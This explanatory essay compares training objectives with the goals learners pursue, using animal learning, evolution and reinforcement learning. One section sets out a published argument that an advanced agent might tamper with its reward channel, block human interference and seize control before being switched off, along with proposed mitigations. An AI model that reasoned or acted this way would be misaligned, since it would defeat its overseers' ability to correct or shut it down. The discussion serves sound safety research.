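# The training objective that shapes a learner versus the goals the learner pursues

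## What a training objective is and what a goal is

A training objective is the quantity that selection or learning tends to raise or lower as it changes a learner. A goal is an outcome that the learner pursues. Evolution, brain development and neural network training all have something that serves as a training objective. Biologists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about how it relates to the goals, if any, of the resulting animals and programs. In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish the two, as when they say that a rat works for reward or that a chess program is trying to win.

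A rat pressing a lever for food is a simple case in which the training objective and the learner's goal differ. In a typical set-up, which *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval* describes, hungry rats press a lever that only occasionally delivers a food pellet. If the experimenter lets a trained rat eat its fill and then returns it to the lever, the rat does not immediately press less, even though a pellet is now worth little to it. According to Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, rats adjust only after they have eaten that food while full. So for a while, the rat keeps doing something that the same training would hardly teach a full rat.

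This rat learned to press the lever more often because of what followed its presses. The signal that drove the learning was an event in its brain when a pellet arrived. What the rat now seeks is a separate question. It may seek the pellet or the sound of the feeder, or it may seek nothing and press simply because the sight of the lever triggers a press.

A reward, such as a food pellet, is different from a reward signal. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, takes this distinction from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz. In his account, rewards are objects or events that make an animal come back for more, while neurons inside the animal produce reward signals. From here on, "reward signal" means the number, or the equivalent neural event, that a learner receives and that changes its later behaviour. The reward function is the rule that assigns reward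 signals to situations or actions.

Somebody writes the reward function in a computer program, but the origin of an animal's reward function is harder to explain. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, describes a puzzle posed by the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield. They point out that an animal doesn't receive points as a video game player does, and that the taste of an apple is just another sensation, so the animal itself has to turn sensations into rewards. A common answer is that evolution supplied the conversion. If so, a rat has two training objectives. Its learning tends to increase reward, and the evolution of its reward function tended to increase inclusive fitness, a measure of an organism's effect on the spread of its genes that includes effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness.

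Singh and colleagues formalized this arrangement. In their model, a fitness function scores an agent's whole lifetime, and a search looks for the reward function that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness. The best reward function need not resemble the fitness function. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore unfamiliar places than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Singh and colleagues favour the explanation that exploring became rewarding in itself because it helped the rats' ancestors reproduce, so rats do not have to learn in their own lifetimes that exploring leads to food.

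### How selection, gradient descent and reinforcement learning change a learner

Natural selection changes a population when organisms that inherit certain genes leave more descendants than others, so that those genes become more common in the next generation. An animal's reproductive success provides little information about its genes, because it is a single result for a whole life and does not show which genes contributed to it. Mutations also occur without any relation to what the organism needs, as the evolutionary biologist Mayr (1961) stressed in *Cause and Effect in Biology*.

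Gradient descent changes one neural network, by adjusting its weights, the numbers that fix what output the network gives for each input. The training objective is usually a loss, a measure of error that training should lower. Calculus yields the slope of the loss for every weight separately: which way the loss would move, and how steeply, if that weight grew a little. Each weight then takes a small step downhill:

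new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

Suppose a network has a single weight and multiplies its input by that weight. The input is 2, the correct output is 6 and the weight is 1, so the network outputs 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises from 1 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Selection, which has no slope to follow, would need variants with weights of, say, 0.9 and 1.1, and the one with the smaller error would leave more copies.

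Reinforcement learning changes a policy, the mapping from what a learner observes to what it does. The learner tries actions and receives rewards, and its training objective is the total reward it can expect over time. A reward carries less information than a correct answer because it grades the action taken without showing what a better one would have been. The learner also has to encounter a reward before it can learn from it. A rat that never touches the lever gets no evidence that pressing it brings a reward. Reinforcement learning can be used together with gradient descent, since reinforcement learning is a kind of learning problem and gradient descent is a way of changing weights. Many current systems use rewards to estimate which way the weights should move and then take a gradient step.

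### The temporal-difference update

Rewards often come late, so a learner needs a way to credit the steps that led to them. Many reinforcement-learning methods therefore keep a value for each situation, an estimate of the reward still to come. In Haas's example, grinding coffee beans has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee, even though grinding isn't worth doing for its own sake.

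Temporal-difference learning improves such estimates without waiting for the final outcome. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday a 60 per cent chance. The method corrects Monday's forecast on Tuesday, before Saturday's weather is known, by moving it towards the newer forecast. With a learning rate of 0.5, which closes half the gap, Monday's 90 per cent becomes 75.

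For an animal that hears a tone and then gets food, the rule is:

new value of tone = old value of tone + learning rate × (reward + value of what comes next − old value of tone)

The quantity in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. Let the food count as a reward of 1, let the trial end with the food, so that the value of what comes next is 0, and let the learning rate be 0.5. (Fuller versions of the rule also multiply the next value by a discount factor, so that distant rewards count for less.)

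| Pairing of tone and food | Value of tone before | Prediction error | Value of tone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

As the value rises towards 1, the error shrinks towards 0. If the experimenter puts a light before the tone after the second pairing, the light's value goes from 0 to 0.375 on its first appearance, although no food follows the light directly. In this way, value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever predicts it. Neuroscientists became interested in the rule because the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows the prediction error.

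The rule by itself only improves predictions. It produces useful behaviour when the learner also has a policy that favours actions leading to higher-valued situations. The number 0.75 would be the same if the tone predicted water, or anything else with a reward of 1, so it doesn't identify the reward as food. A learner with such values alone could behave sensibly around tones and levers without encoding any outcome it was trying to bring about.

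### Represented goals and behavioural goals

A represented goal is an outcome that the learner encodes internally and uses to choose among actions. Psychologists often reserve the word "goal" for this. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of one brain region's role in choice, defines a goal as the internal representation of an outcome that the animal has currently chosen as its target. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, discusses a criterion from the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, which requires the animal to show some knowledge of how its behaviour leads to the outcome and some sign of wanting that outcome. The temporal-difference learner in the last paragraph would fail the knowledge requirement.

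A behavioural goal is an outcome that a learner's behaviour fits, whether or not anything inside the learner encodes that outcome. The goal is a description that an observer tries out. *Intentional policy graphs*, which sets out a method for explaining artificial agents, treats an agent's desires as an observer's hypotheses about what the agent will do. For a program that balances a rod on a moving cart, one such hypothesis is that the program will keep the rod upright.

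A behavioural goal can be attributed to any object, including one that does not search for ways to achieve it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which can be described as pursuing the goal of keeping water in a bottle, although only its designer searched for ways to do that. For any object, one can write down an objective that its behaviour perfectly achieves: score 1 for doing exactly what it does, and 0 otherwise. A behavioural goal is therefore worth stating only when it is simpler than a list of the learner's behaviour and predicts what the learner will do in situations nobody has yet observed.

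A training objective and a goal can also differ in that prediction, and the basic test is to create a situation in which the training objective and a candidate goal require different actions. In the standard thought experiment, again from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to run mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in every training maze, and the agent's success there can't show which goal it has. Redness is a proxy, meaning something that coincided with the training objective during training but may not later. The experimenter then puts the agent in a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, and watches which one it heads for.

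An agent that goes straight to the red object can still navigate mazes, so its behaviour is evidence that its goal is not to reach a door. We learn little about an agent's goals if it blunders into walls, because it has lost the skill to navigate. The experimenter must also keep the agent from learning during the test, or reward at the blue door will soon train a new preference. Even a clean result rules out only one candidate goal, since an agent that heads for the red object might be heading for the brightest thing in view.

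The maze also doesn't show whether the agent has a represented goal. The agent might encode "red object" as a target and plan a route there, or a patch of red in its view might trigger forward movement. Experiments on rats can show somewhat more, because experimenters can change what pressing a lever does while keeping the chamber the same. *The three principles of action* describes one version, in which pressing the lever now stops the food. A rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing, while a rat that presses to get food stops. A rat that stops before it has had time to learn a new habit must be using some information about what its presses do. An observer could not have told the two rats apart during training, and Dickinson found that the same activity can be either an action or a habit, depending on the kind of training.

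### Ultimate and proximate causes

Biologists have a related distinction between ultimate causes, which explain why a trait was selected, and proximate causes, which explain how it works now. Mayr introduced most of them to it with the example of a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. He gave two ultimate causes, which are ultimate because they have a history of selection over thousands of generations. Warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, and this one had inherited a constitution that responds to certain cues, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it. The proximate causes, which acted on the bird's physiology, were that the days had shortened past a certain point and a mass of cold air had arrived that day.

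All four can be true together, and Mayr thought that many heated disputes in biology arose because one party gave a proximate cause and the other an ultimate cause for the same thing. It is easy to confuse the two when discussing goals as well. There are migrating warblers today because warblers that flew south left more offspring, but this does not show that a bird was thinking about offspring, or even winter, on the night it left. Mayr held that an individual can act purposefully because it carries a programme that directs its behaviour, but that natural selection cannot act purposefully.

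The inherited programme may also leave the target open. A newly hatched goose follows the first moving thing it can, so selection has given it a way of acquiring a target. Selection gave the cowbird, by contrast, something close to a fixed target. A young cowbird that grew up in a warbler's nest later seeks out other cowbirds, though it has never seen one.

Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, object that the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes fits migration better than it fits many other cases. Warblers' migration does not change the seasons, but peacocks' tails evolved because peahens preferred them, and that preference evolved along with the tails. The choices of living peahens are a proximate cause, yet they are also part of the ultimate explanation. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the current policy determines which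 situations the learner meets and therefore which rewards can change it.

Training within a lifetime does not fit neatly into Mayr's division between proximate and ultimate causes. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four problems: causation, survival value, evolution, and development in the individual. For a rat pressing a lever, causation covers its hunger and the sight of the lever, and development covers the sessions in which it learned to press. Survival value and evolution concern a history that predates the laboratory. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* notes that rats handle levers in much the way that rodents attack live crickets, so pressing draws on an older repertoire of feeding behaviour. Mayr would have called the training sessions proximate causes, since they fall within one animal's life. But they resemble an ultimate cause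 of what the rat does today, because they explain why it has this policy and not another. Training similarly explains why a neural network has its particular weights. Once training stops, the network's outputs depend on those weights and on its inputs, and the training objective plays no further part in determining them.

### Four views of the relation

Some hold that learners come to pursue what they are trained on. This is close to what Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the reward hypothesis, that goals and purposes amount to maximizing expected total reward. Others hold that selection tends to produce learners that pursue proxies, so the objective by which training selects a system (the base objective) can differ from the one the system uses in its own search for actions (the mesa-objective). A third view is that reward shapes the learner's dispositions but does not thereby become its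 goal. A fourth is that whether a learner has a goal at all depends on how well its behaviour can be interpreted in terms of goals, or on the function its inner states serve.

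## The view that learners come to pursue what they are trained on

Much of the case for this view comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers routinely describe their agents as trying to get reward. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. He proposed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximizing the expected sum of a number that a learner receives. For example, if the goal is to leave a maze quickly, a designer could set a reward of −1 for every step until the exit, so that the quickest route has the highest total.

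The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can describe, so someone could accept it and still doubt that an agent trained on a reward of −1 per step will end up pursuing speed. Sutton's standard for having a goal is also easy to meet. According to Matuschak's summary of one of Sutton's essays in *Rich Sutton*, a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour, so a behavioural goal is enough.

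In their textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto make the stronger claim that a reinforcement learning agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it ...", even if it never reaches the maximum (quoted in Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). "Agent" here can mean the whole system, including the procedure that updates the policy. While that procedure runs and works as intended, the system tends to gain more reward. It is harder to say whether the policy alone would pursue reward after learning stops.

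### Goals that a reward function can and cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the reward hypothesis for Markov reward functions, the standard kind in reinforcement learning. A Markov reward function depends only on the current situation, the current action and perhaps the next situation. They imagined a designer who uses rewards to convey a task to a learner. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of situations and actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can capture.

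In a simplified version of one of their examples, Bob alternates between a kitchen and a hall, and in each room he presses a red or a blue button. Alice accepts any policy that presses red in at least one room. Naming the kitchen button first, she therefore wants red-red, red-blue and blue-red to tie for the highest total reward, and blue-blue to get less. For red-red to tie with red-blue, the two buttons in the hall must earn the same reward, and for red-red to tie with blue-red, the two buttons in the kitchen must as well. But then blue-blue ties with the other three, so no choice of rewards gives Alice what she wants.

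She could stop requiring the three acceptable policies to tie, and give a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue. Blue-blue would come last, as it should, but red-red would score higher than the other two acceptable policies. Or she could make the reward in the hall depend on which button Bob pressed in the kitchen, which would work, but the reward function would no longer be Markov. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient procedure for finding a suitable Markov reward function for a given task or determining that none exists.

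In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify exactly which goals the hypothesis covers, treating a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes. According to Abel and colleagues' summary in *Three Dogmas*, a Markov reward function can capture those preferences only if they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about timing. The completeness axiom, for example, requires that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Abel and colleagues doubt that this holds for happiness and justice, or even for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) also object to relying on a single number in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

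Another of the axioms excludes a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Let u be the reward for each prize, with 0 for nothing. Preferring the certain million requires

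0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million)

and preferring the 10 per cent chance of $5 million requires the reverse. No assignment of rewards to prizes produces both choices. Abel and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using rewards but notice what they give up, and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

These results limit what a designer can specify with a reward, but they do not determine what a learner will pursue. A network with a memory might well learn to press red at least once, even though a designer cannot specify exactly that task with a Markov reward function.

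### Reward and intelligence

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. They warn readers not to confuse this claim with the reward hypothesis. A squirrel that only had to keep hunger down would still need perception to pick out good nuts, memory to find the ones it had stored, and some social skill to bluff other squirrels about where they were. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents will in practice acquire such abilities in rich environments, but they don't guarantee how much experience this would take.

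Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every earlier step. It got no reward for good openings, but it discovered new ones because they helped it win. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximization is not enough to explain many of the activities the hypothesis is meant to cover, including perception, language and learning. Maximizing a reward may also not require the abilities one expects. Silver and colleagues think a kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness would need to understand utensils and talk to the family, but it could also keep the kitchen clean by getting rid of whatever makes the mess.

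Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about abilities, and they argue that very different rewards can produce similar ones. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might learn to navigate, use tools, persuade people to help it and set up a company. If they are right, an observer who sees an agent do all this learns little about which reward it was trained on, and even less about whether it pursues that reward.

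### Training on many different tasks

The agent in the red-door mazes could succeed by heading for red things because every door was red. If training also included mazes with blue doors, that strategy would sometimes fail. Proponents argue that if training is varied enough, every proxy will fail somewhere, and only behaviour that tracks reward will score well everywhere.

Michael Cohen, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, develops this argument in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He imagines an agent that keeps entering unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. Earlier games may help it guess what earns points in a new one, but it can't be sure. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays finding out where reward comes from and the rest getting as much as it can. Cohen calls this deliberately optimizing reward.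 He expects an agent with this strategy to consider it in other settings too and find that it works there.

His argument is convincing for tasks in which the source of reward changes and the agent can observe the reward. Cohen concedes that other tasks don't require the strategy, since an agent that simply tries to win at chess can collect more reward than any human. It is less clear that the strategy would spread to those tasks, because an agent could investigate unfamiliar games and still play chess from fixed responses, earning the same reward with less computation.

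Training on varied games also leaves at least one proxy intact, the score on the screen. If the displayed score always matches the reward signal, an agent that pursues the score earns as much reward as one that pursues the signal. A designer could add games with misleading scoreboards, but each added game rules out only the proxies that don't match the reward signal in that game.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen considers an agent that learned to reach a star that was always on the right of the screen. When the star moves to the left, he says, a capable agent should try whichever target seems more likely to be rewarded, the star or the right side of the screen, and then adjust to the reward it gets. In his view, agents that cannot do this are less capable. But Cohen acknowledges that the agents in some such experiments may no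 longer receive rewards after training, in which case they cannot adjust in this way.

### Planning with estimates of reward

Some programs use an estimate of future reward every time they choose an action. AlphaZero, for example, learns to estimate how a game is likely to end from a given position. It then looks ahead through possible moves and favours those that lead to positions with high estimates. This is better evidence that the program represents a goal than success at Go alone would be, because a quantity inside the program stands for how good an outcome is, and the program uses it to choose moves.

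However, the estimate may be wrong about what brings reward. Suppose a planning agent trains in the red-door mazes and learns to predict a reward of 1 for anything red. In a maze with a blue door, it will plan an efficient route to a red object, because planning makes it better at reaching whatever it predicts will bring reward. It will get 0 when it arrives and, if it is still learning, will lower its estimate for red objects. But it will not learn that the blue door is worth 1 until it tries the door.

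AlphaZero mostly avoids this problem because its designers gave it the rules of Go, including the rule for who has won. Its search covers only board positions, so it cannot consider altering the computer that records the result. We can reasonably say that it pursues winning, which is what its reward function rewards. An agent that has to learn how the world works must also work out what its reward depends on, without being given the rules.

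### A learning procedure inside the network

Many training rules make an action more likely after it has brought reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward can shape a learner in this way without becoming its goal. In reply, the essayist Gwern points out that such a simple rule can train a network to carry out its own, more sophisticated learning procedure, which takes reward as an input and works to increase it.

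He compares two networks that choose between two levers. The first has no memory and receives no inputs. Only the left lever gives a reward during its training, so it learns to choose left. If the experimenter then stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left indefinitely. The second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time during training. It can learn to switch levers after a run of failures, and it will still do so after training stops, although its weights no longer change.

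Suppose the left lever has been giving a reward 80 per cent of the time and the right lever 20 per cent, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they have just swapped. A failure on the left lever is four times as likely if they have. The odds of a swap start at 5 to 95, rise to 80 to 95 after two failures in a row, and reach 320 to 95 after three. An agent that maximizes reward would switch levers after about the third failure, and long training would push such a network towards doing the same, even though nobody programmed this calculation into it.

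Gwern's example is a good reply to anyone who infers from a simple training rule that the resulting policy cannot pursue reward, but it does not show that most trained policies do. Even in the example, the network might be following a fixed rule, "switch after three failures", without estimating which lever is better. An experimenter could check by making the better lever give a reward 95 per cent of the time and the other lever 5 per cent. After some experience of the new odds, a network that estimated them would switch after one or two failures, while one following the fixed rule would still switch after three.

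The inner procedure also works on the reward that the network receives as an input, so it would follow false rewards if the experimenter supplied them after training. Many systems receive no reward signal once they are in use. Gwern's argument applies to them only if something else in their input, such as a score or a user's thanks, plays the same role.

### Reward as the simpler hypothesis

Another argument is that if training favours compact solutions, it might favour the goal of doing whatever raises the reward signal. That goal covers every task and gets no longer as tasks are added. After training on hundreds of tasks, a learner would need a long list to cover the proxies that worked, such as checkmate in chess, coins in one video game and praise from a user.

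For a single task, the comparison can reverse. Cohen says in his interview with Hear This Idea that "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that simulates a chess game and issues rewards. A phrase that is short in English may be complex for a network, which would have to represent the reward signal and what affects it. Cohen answers that some agents will need most of these representations anyway. If an agent's work already requires it to understand cameras and computers, a hypothesis about its own reward channel adds little complexity. So the argument from simplicity depends heavily on what the agent has to know for other reasons, and there is no agreed way to measure how simple a goal is for a network.

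### The number on the screen

Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne built on this idea in their 2022 paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. In the interview, Cohen explains it using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn to improve the world.

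The agent, however, has two hypotheses that fit everything it has observed. The reward may be the number on the box, or it may be the number the camera records. They make different predictions only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a piece of paper with a 1 on it.

| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Reward the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day in training | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
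| A paper with a 1 covers the box | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that tries this will conclude that its reward depends on the camera. If it plans far ahead, its best course is to make sure the camera sees a 1 for as long as possible, which means preventing people from interfering. This would be reward tampering, in which the agent changes the mechanism that produces the reward signal instead of doing the task. The interviewers suggested that the agent could more easily rewrite its own memory. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off, so it would still need to take control first.

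The argument rests on six assumptions, the last of which appears in an article by Cohen and Hutter that The Decoder reposted:

1. The agent is at least as good as humans at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands the value of gathering information.
3. It does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
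4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. It has some course of action available that would give it enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a direct contest.

A rough calculation shows how several of these work together. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 1 per cent chance, and could gain an extra 0.1 of reward per step by exploiting it. Over a million steps, the expected gain from testing the hypothesis is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, so a test is worthwhile even if it gives up a lot of reward. If the agent gives the hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance and cares only about the next five rewards, the expected gain is 0.0000000005, and hardly any test would be worth the reward it gives up.

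Designers have some influence over these conditions. Cohen describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts, which would make it avoid experiments nobody has tried. He also describes agents that care only about rewards in the near future, so they have little reason to pursue a long-term plan to take control. One of the interviewers proposed putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to teach the agent that the camera's number is not the real reward. Cohen imagined doing this with a button that tells the agent when a reward doesn't count. He answered that the agent could then believe that reward is the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. That hypothesis is a little more complicated, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough such complications could make an agent disregard it. In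 his essay, Cohen gives a 25 per cent chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35 per cent of the very advanced agents that people run without trying to avoid the problem. His figures are personal judgements, chosen to err on the side of optimism.

The largest gap is that the argument starts with an agent that chooses actions to maximize the reward it predicts. It addresses what such an agent might take its reward to be, but we still need a reason to think that training produces one. Cohen thinks part of this dispute is verbal. If he says that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, and somebody else says that it just wants to win, he thinks they are describing the same program. That seems right for chess, but in other cases the two descriptions suggest different behavior. An agent that is uncertain where its reward comes from has a reason to put paper in front of the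 camera, while an agent that just wants the world to be better does not, even if it knows exactly how the camera works.

### Perfect training and finite training

Cohen expects training to eliminate more and more of the policies that miss out on reward. People don't usually aim to maximize their inclusive fitness, which he attributes partly to evolution being a slow and crude optimizer. Better reinforcement learning algorithms should discard such policies much faster than evolution does. They can also train a policy on imagined situations. Evolution has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, he says, whereas a training program with a good model of the world could generate such a case before it arose.

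Perfect training would find a policy with the highest possible expected reward, but expected reward depends only on the situations a policy actually reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* discusses two policies that act identically in the starting situation but would act differently in another situation that neither ever reaches. No Markov reward function can give one a higher value than the other, so perfect training would not favor either one.

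If training covered every situation an agent could face, a perfect policy would get the most reward available in each. Getting the most reward would then be its behavioural goal. It might still have no represented goal, since a vast table of responses could produce the same behaviour. It also might not do what its designers intended. If some training situations allowed it to tamper with the reward signal, and tampering earned more reward than doing the task, perfect training would favour a policy that tampers.

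Actual training is finite and can easily miss rare cases. Suppose that 1 maze in 1,000 has a blue door and a red object elsewhere, while in all the others the door is the only red thing. An agent that heads for red things will earn 999 rewards in 1,000 mazes on average, and an agent that heads for doors will earn 1,000, so perfect training would favour doors. But in a run of 500 training mazes there is a 61 per cent chance that the exception never comes up, and if it comes up once, the agent has one failure to learn from and 499 successes. A longer run helps only because it contains more exceptions. If every door in training is red and nothing else is, five million mazes give the agent no more reason to head for doors than five hundred do.

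## The view that selection produces learners that pursue proxies

Even very long training leaves a proxy in place if the proxy and the training objective always coincide during training. Proponents of the second view think something like this happened to humans. For about four billion years, natural selection has favoured whatever spread genes. On this view, people pursue food, sex, status and the like because these used to go together with spreading genes.

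In *The Past Explains the Present*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) describe people as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-strivers". They use "adaptation" to mean a feature that recurs in each generation because it helped to spread the genes behind it in the past. An adaptation works the same way today whether or not it still helps to spread those genes.

Tooby and Cosmides' main example comes from Israeli kibbutzim. Children who spend their first years together tend to have little sexual interest in each other later. Tooby and Cosmides think this response evolved because a child's early companions were usually siblings, and inbreeding produces less healthy offspring. In the kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up together in small groups also showed little sexual interest in each other later. A researcher who assumed that people maximize fitness would have to look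 for a hidden reproductive benefit in avoiding these suitable partners. Tooby and Cosmides can explain the avoidance without one, because on their account growing up together triggers the response even when the children are unrelated.

### Why fitness is a poor guide to action

An individual can't easily use fitness as a goal because the evidence of what improves it comes too late. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a six-month-old infant whose body could devote either 12 or 14 per cent of its metabolic activity to the immune system. The difference may affect whether she has a child at 42, but she can't observe that at six months. Even at the end of her life, she would know how only one of the two allocations had turned out. Selection compares such alternatives across many individuals and generations, and leaves each individual with a sensitivity to cues that used to predict success, such as sweetness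 or pain.

They also argue that no mechanism could maximize fitness in every possible environment. Any decision rule needs cues, and a cue is useful only if it reliably predicts some outcome. Growing up together indicated kinship in one environment but not in the other. Across all possible environments, any cue could accompany any outcome, so cues would be uninformative and a rule that had to work everywhere would have to choose at random. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, makes the point with an analogy taken from one of his opponents, comparing a mind whose only rule was to maximize offspring to a chess program whose only rule was "win".

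This rules out a perfect maximizer, but a learner can have a goal without being perfect at reaching it. A chess program can pursue winning if it also knows the rules and has some way to judge positions. A woman could likewise want as many descendants as possible and use what she knows about medicine and money to get them. But AlphaZero could learn which intermediate steps were good from the results of many finished games, whereas a person gets one life and never sees most of its effects on later generations. An animal born wanting only fitness would also have to inherit a great deal of information about what leads to it. An animal that inherited a liking for those things would behave in much the same way with less mental machinery. So there was little selective pressure for animals to represent fitness as a goal, although this doesn't prove that selection could not produce them.

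Tooby and Cosmides agree that people have represented goals and that they imagine outcomes, compare them and plan. But a planner has to recognize when it is getting closer to its goal, so the goal must involve something it can detect. Someone who feels vindictive, for instance, may have the represented goal of injuring the person who wronged them. On Tooby and Cosmides's account, this tendency evolved because it deterred others, but the vindictive person need not think about deterrence, consciously or unconsciously.

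### Small families, sweeteners and smoking

The best human evidence concerns family size. In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides noted that prosperous people in industrial countries were having far fewer children than they could, and fewer than many poorer families in the same countries. They contrasted this with the Hutterites, a North American religious community whose families, by their account, averaged more than ten children. Hardly anyone outside the community seemed eager to do the same, though the steps involved were few and simple. Birth rates have since fallen further in most of the world.

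Symons adds that these people knowingly choose to have few children. Most of them have met couples with ordinary means and many children, so they know that they could have many more themselves. Someone who wanted to maximize fitness and merely lacked information would change course on learning this. Contraception is especially strong evidence, because people use it deliberately to have sex without reproducing. Having only two children and investing more in each does not usually lead to more descendants, as a defender of fitness as a goal could argue it does. For two children to produce as many grandchildren as ten children would, each would need to have five times as many children, and people from small families in rich countries do not usually have very large families.

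High fertility would not show that people pursue genetic fitness, either. A couple who do not care how many copies of their genes exist may still have ten children because their religion disapproves of contraception. Their behaviour would fit the goal of fitness better than their neighbours' does.

Part of the decline in family size may also come from an evolved response to a cue that is no longer reliable. Paul Turke and Patricia Draper suggest that prosperous women who live far from their relatives may feel poorer than "poor" women in extended families, because the mechanism for assessing resources evolved to respond to nearby kin, not savings. Tooby and Cosmides consider this hypothesis promising. Where it is correct, small families are evidence of a changed environment, but they don't show whether the women wanted descendants.

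The human taste for sugar is a similar case. Symons calls it an adaptation whether or not it is adaptive now. Eating sugar whenever possible was a good policy where it was scarce, but the same appetite can be harmful where sugar is cheap. People would overeat either if they wanted sweetness for its own sake or if they wanted health or descendants but relied on an outdated rule of thumb.

Saccharin provides some evidence about which goal a person pursues, because it tastes sweet but has no nutritional value. A toddler may mistake it for food, but an adult who reads the label and buys it anyway must want the sweetness for some reason other than the calories. Her purchase is evidence against nutrition as her goal, but almost no evidence about whether she pursues fitness or descendants, since avoiding surplus calories may well be good for her.

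Symons also discusses smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. In work from 1985, the anthropologist Robert Bailey found that about half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, which obviously harmed their health. He knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a 12-hour supply. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to obtain wives. These people were skilfully pursuing something that considerably reduced their fitness. But addictive drugs act directly on the brain, and addicts often act against their own goals, so smoking is weaker evidence about goals than a calmly planned small family.

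A moth that circles a lamp is applying an old response to a new situation, whereas people worked out how to make the sweetener and the contraceptive, which provide the taste without the food and the sex without the child. Tooby and Cosmides observe that as technical knowledge grows, it becomes easier to manufacture cues without the benefits that used to come with them. An organism that plans can therefore drift further from fitness than one that only reacts, because it looks for new ways to get the proxy.

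### The reply of the behavioural ecologists

Symons, Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against human behavioural ecologists, who study how people's behaviour affects their reproductive success in the circumstances they live in. In a 1987 passage that Tooby and Cosmides quote, Austin Hughes argued that appealing to past advantages is a weak way to explain widespread behaviour, because such behaviour has consequences for fitness today. He thought people could read their social environment, work out with reasonable certainty which strategy would maximize their inclusive fitness, and adopt it.

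Robin Dunbar suggested that a single underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", produces different customs in different conditions. On this view, cultures should vary, and a search for fixed human tastes is likely to disappoint. Turke's proposed mechanism is a conscious ability to imagine how events might unfold. He argued that people evolved this ability because culture keeps creating new social situations, and that it is general enough to make modern behaviour largely adaptive.

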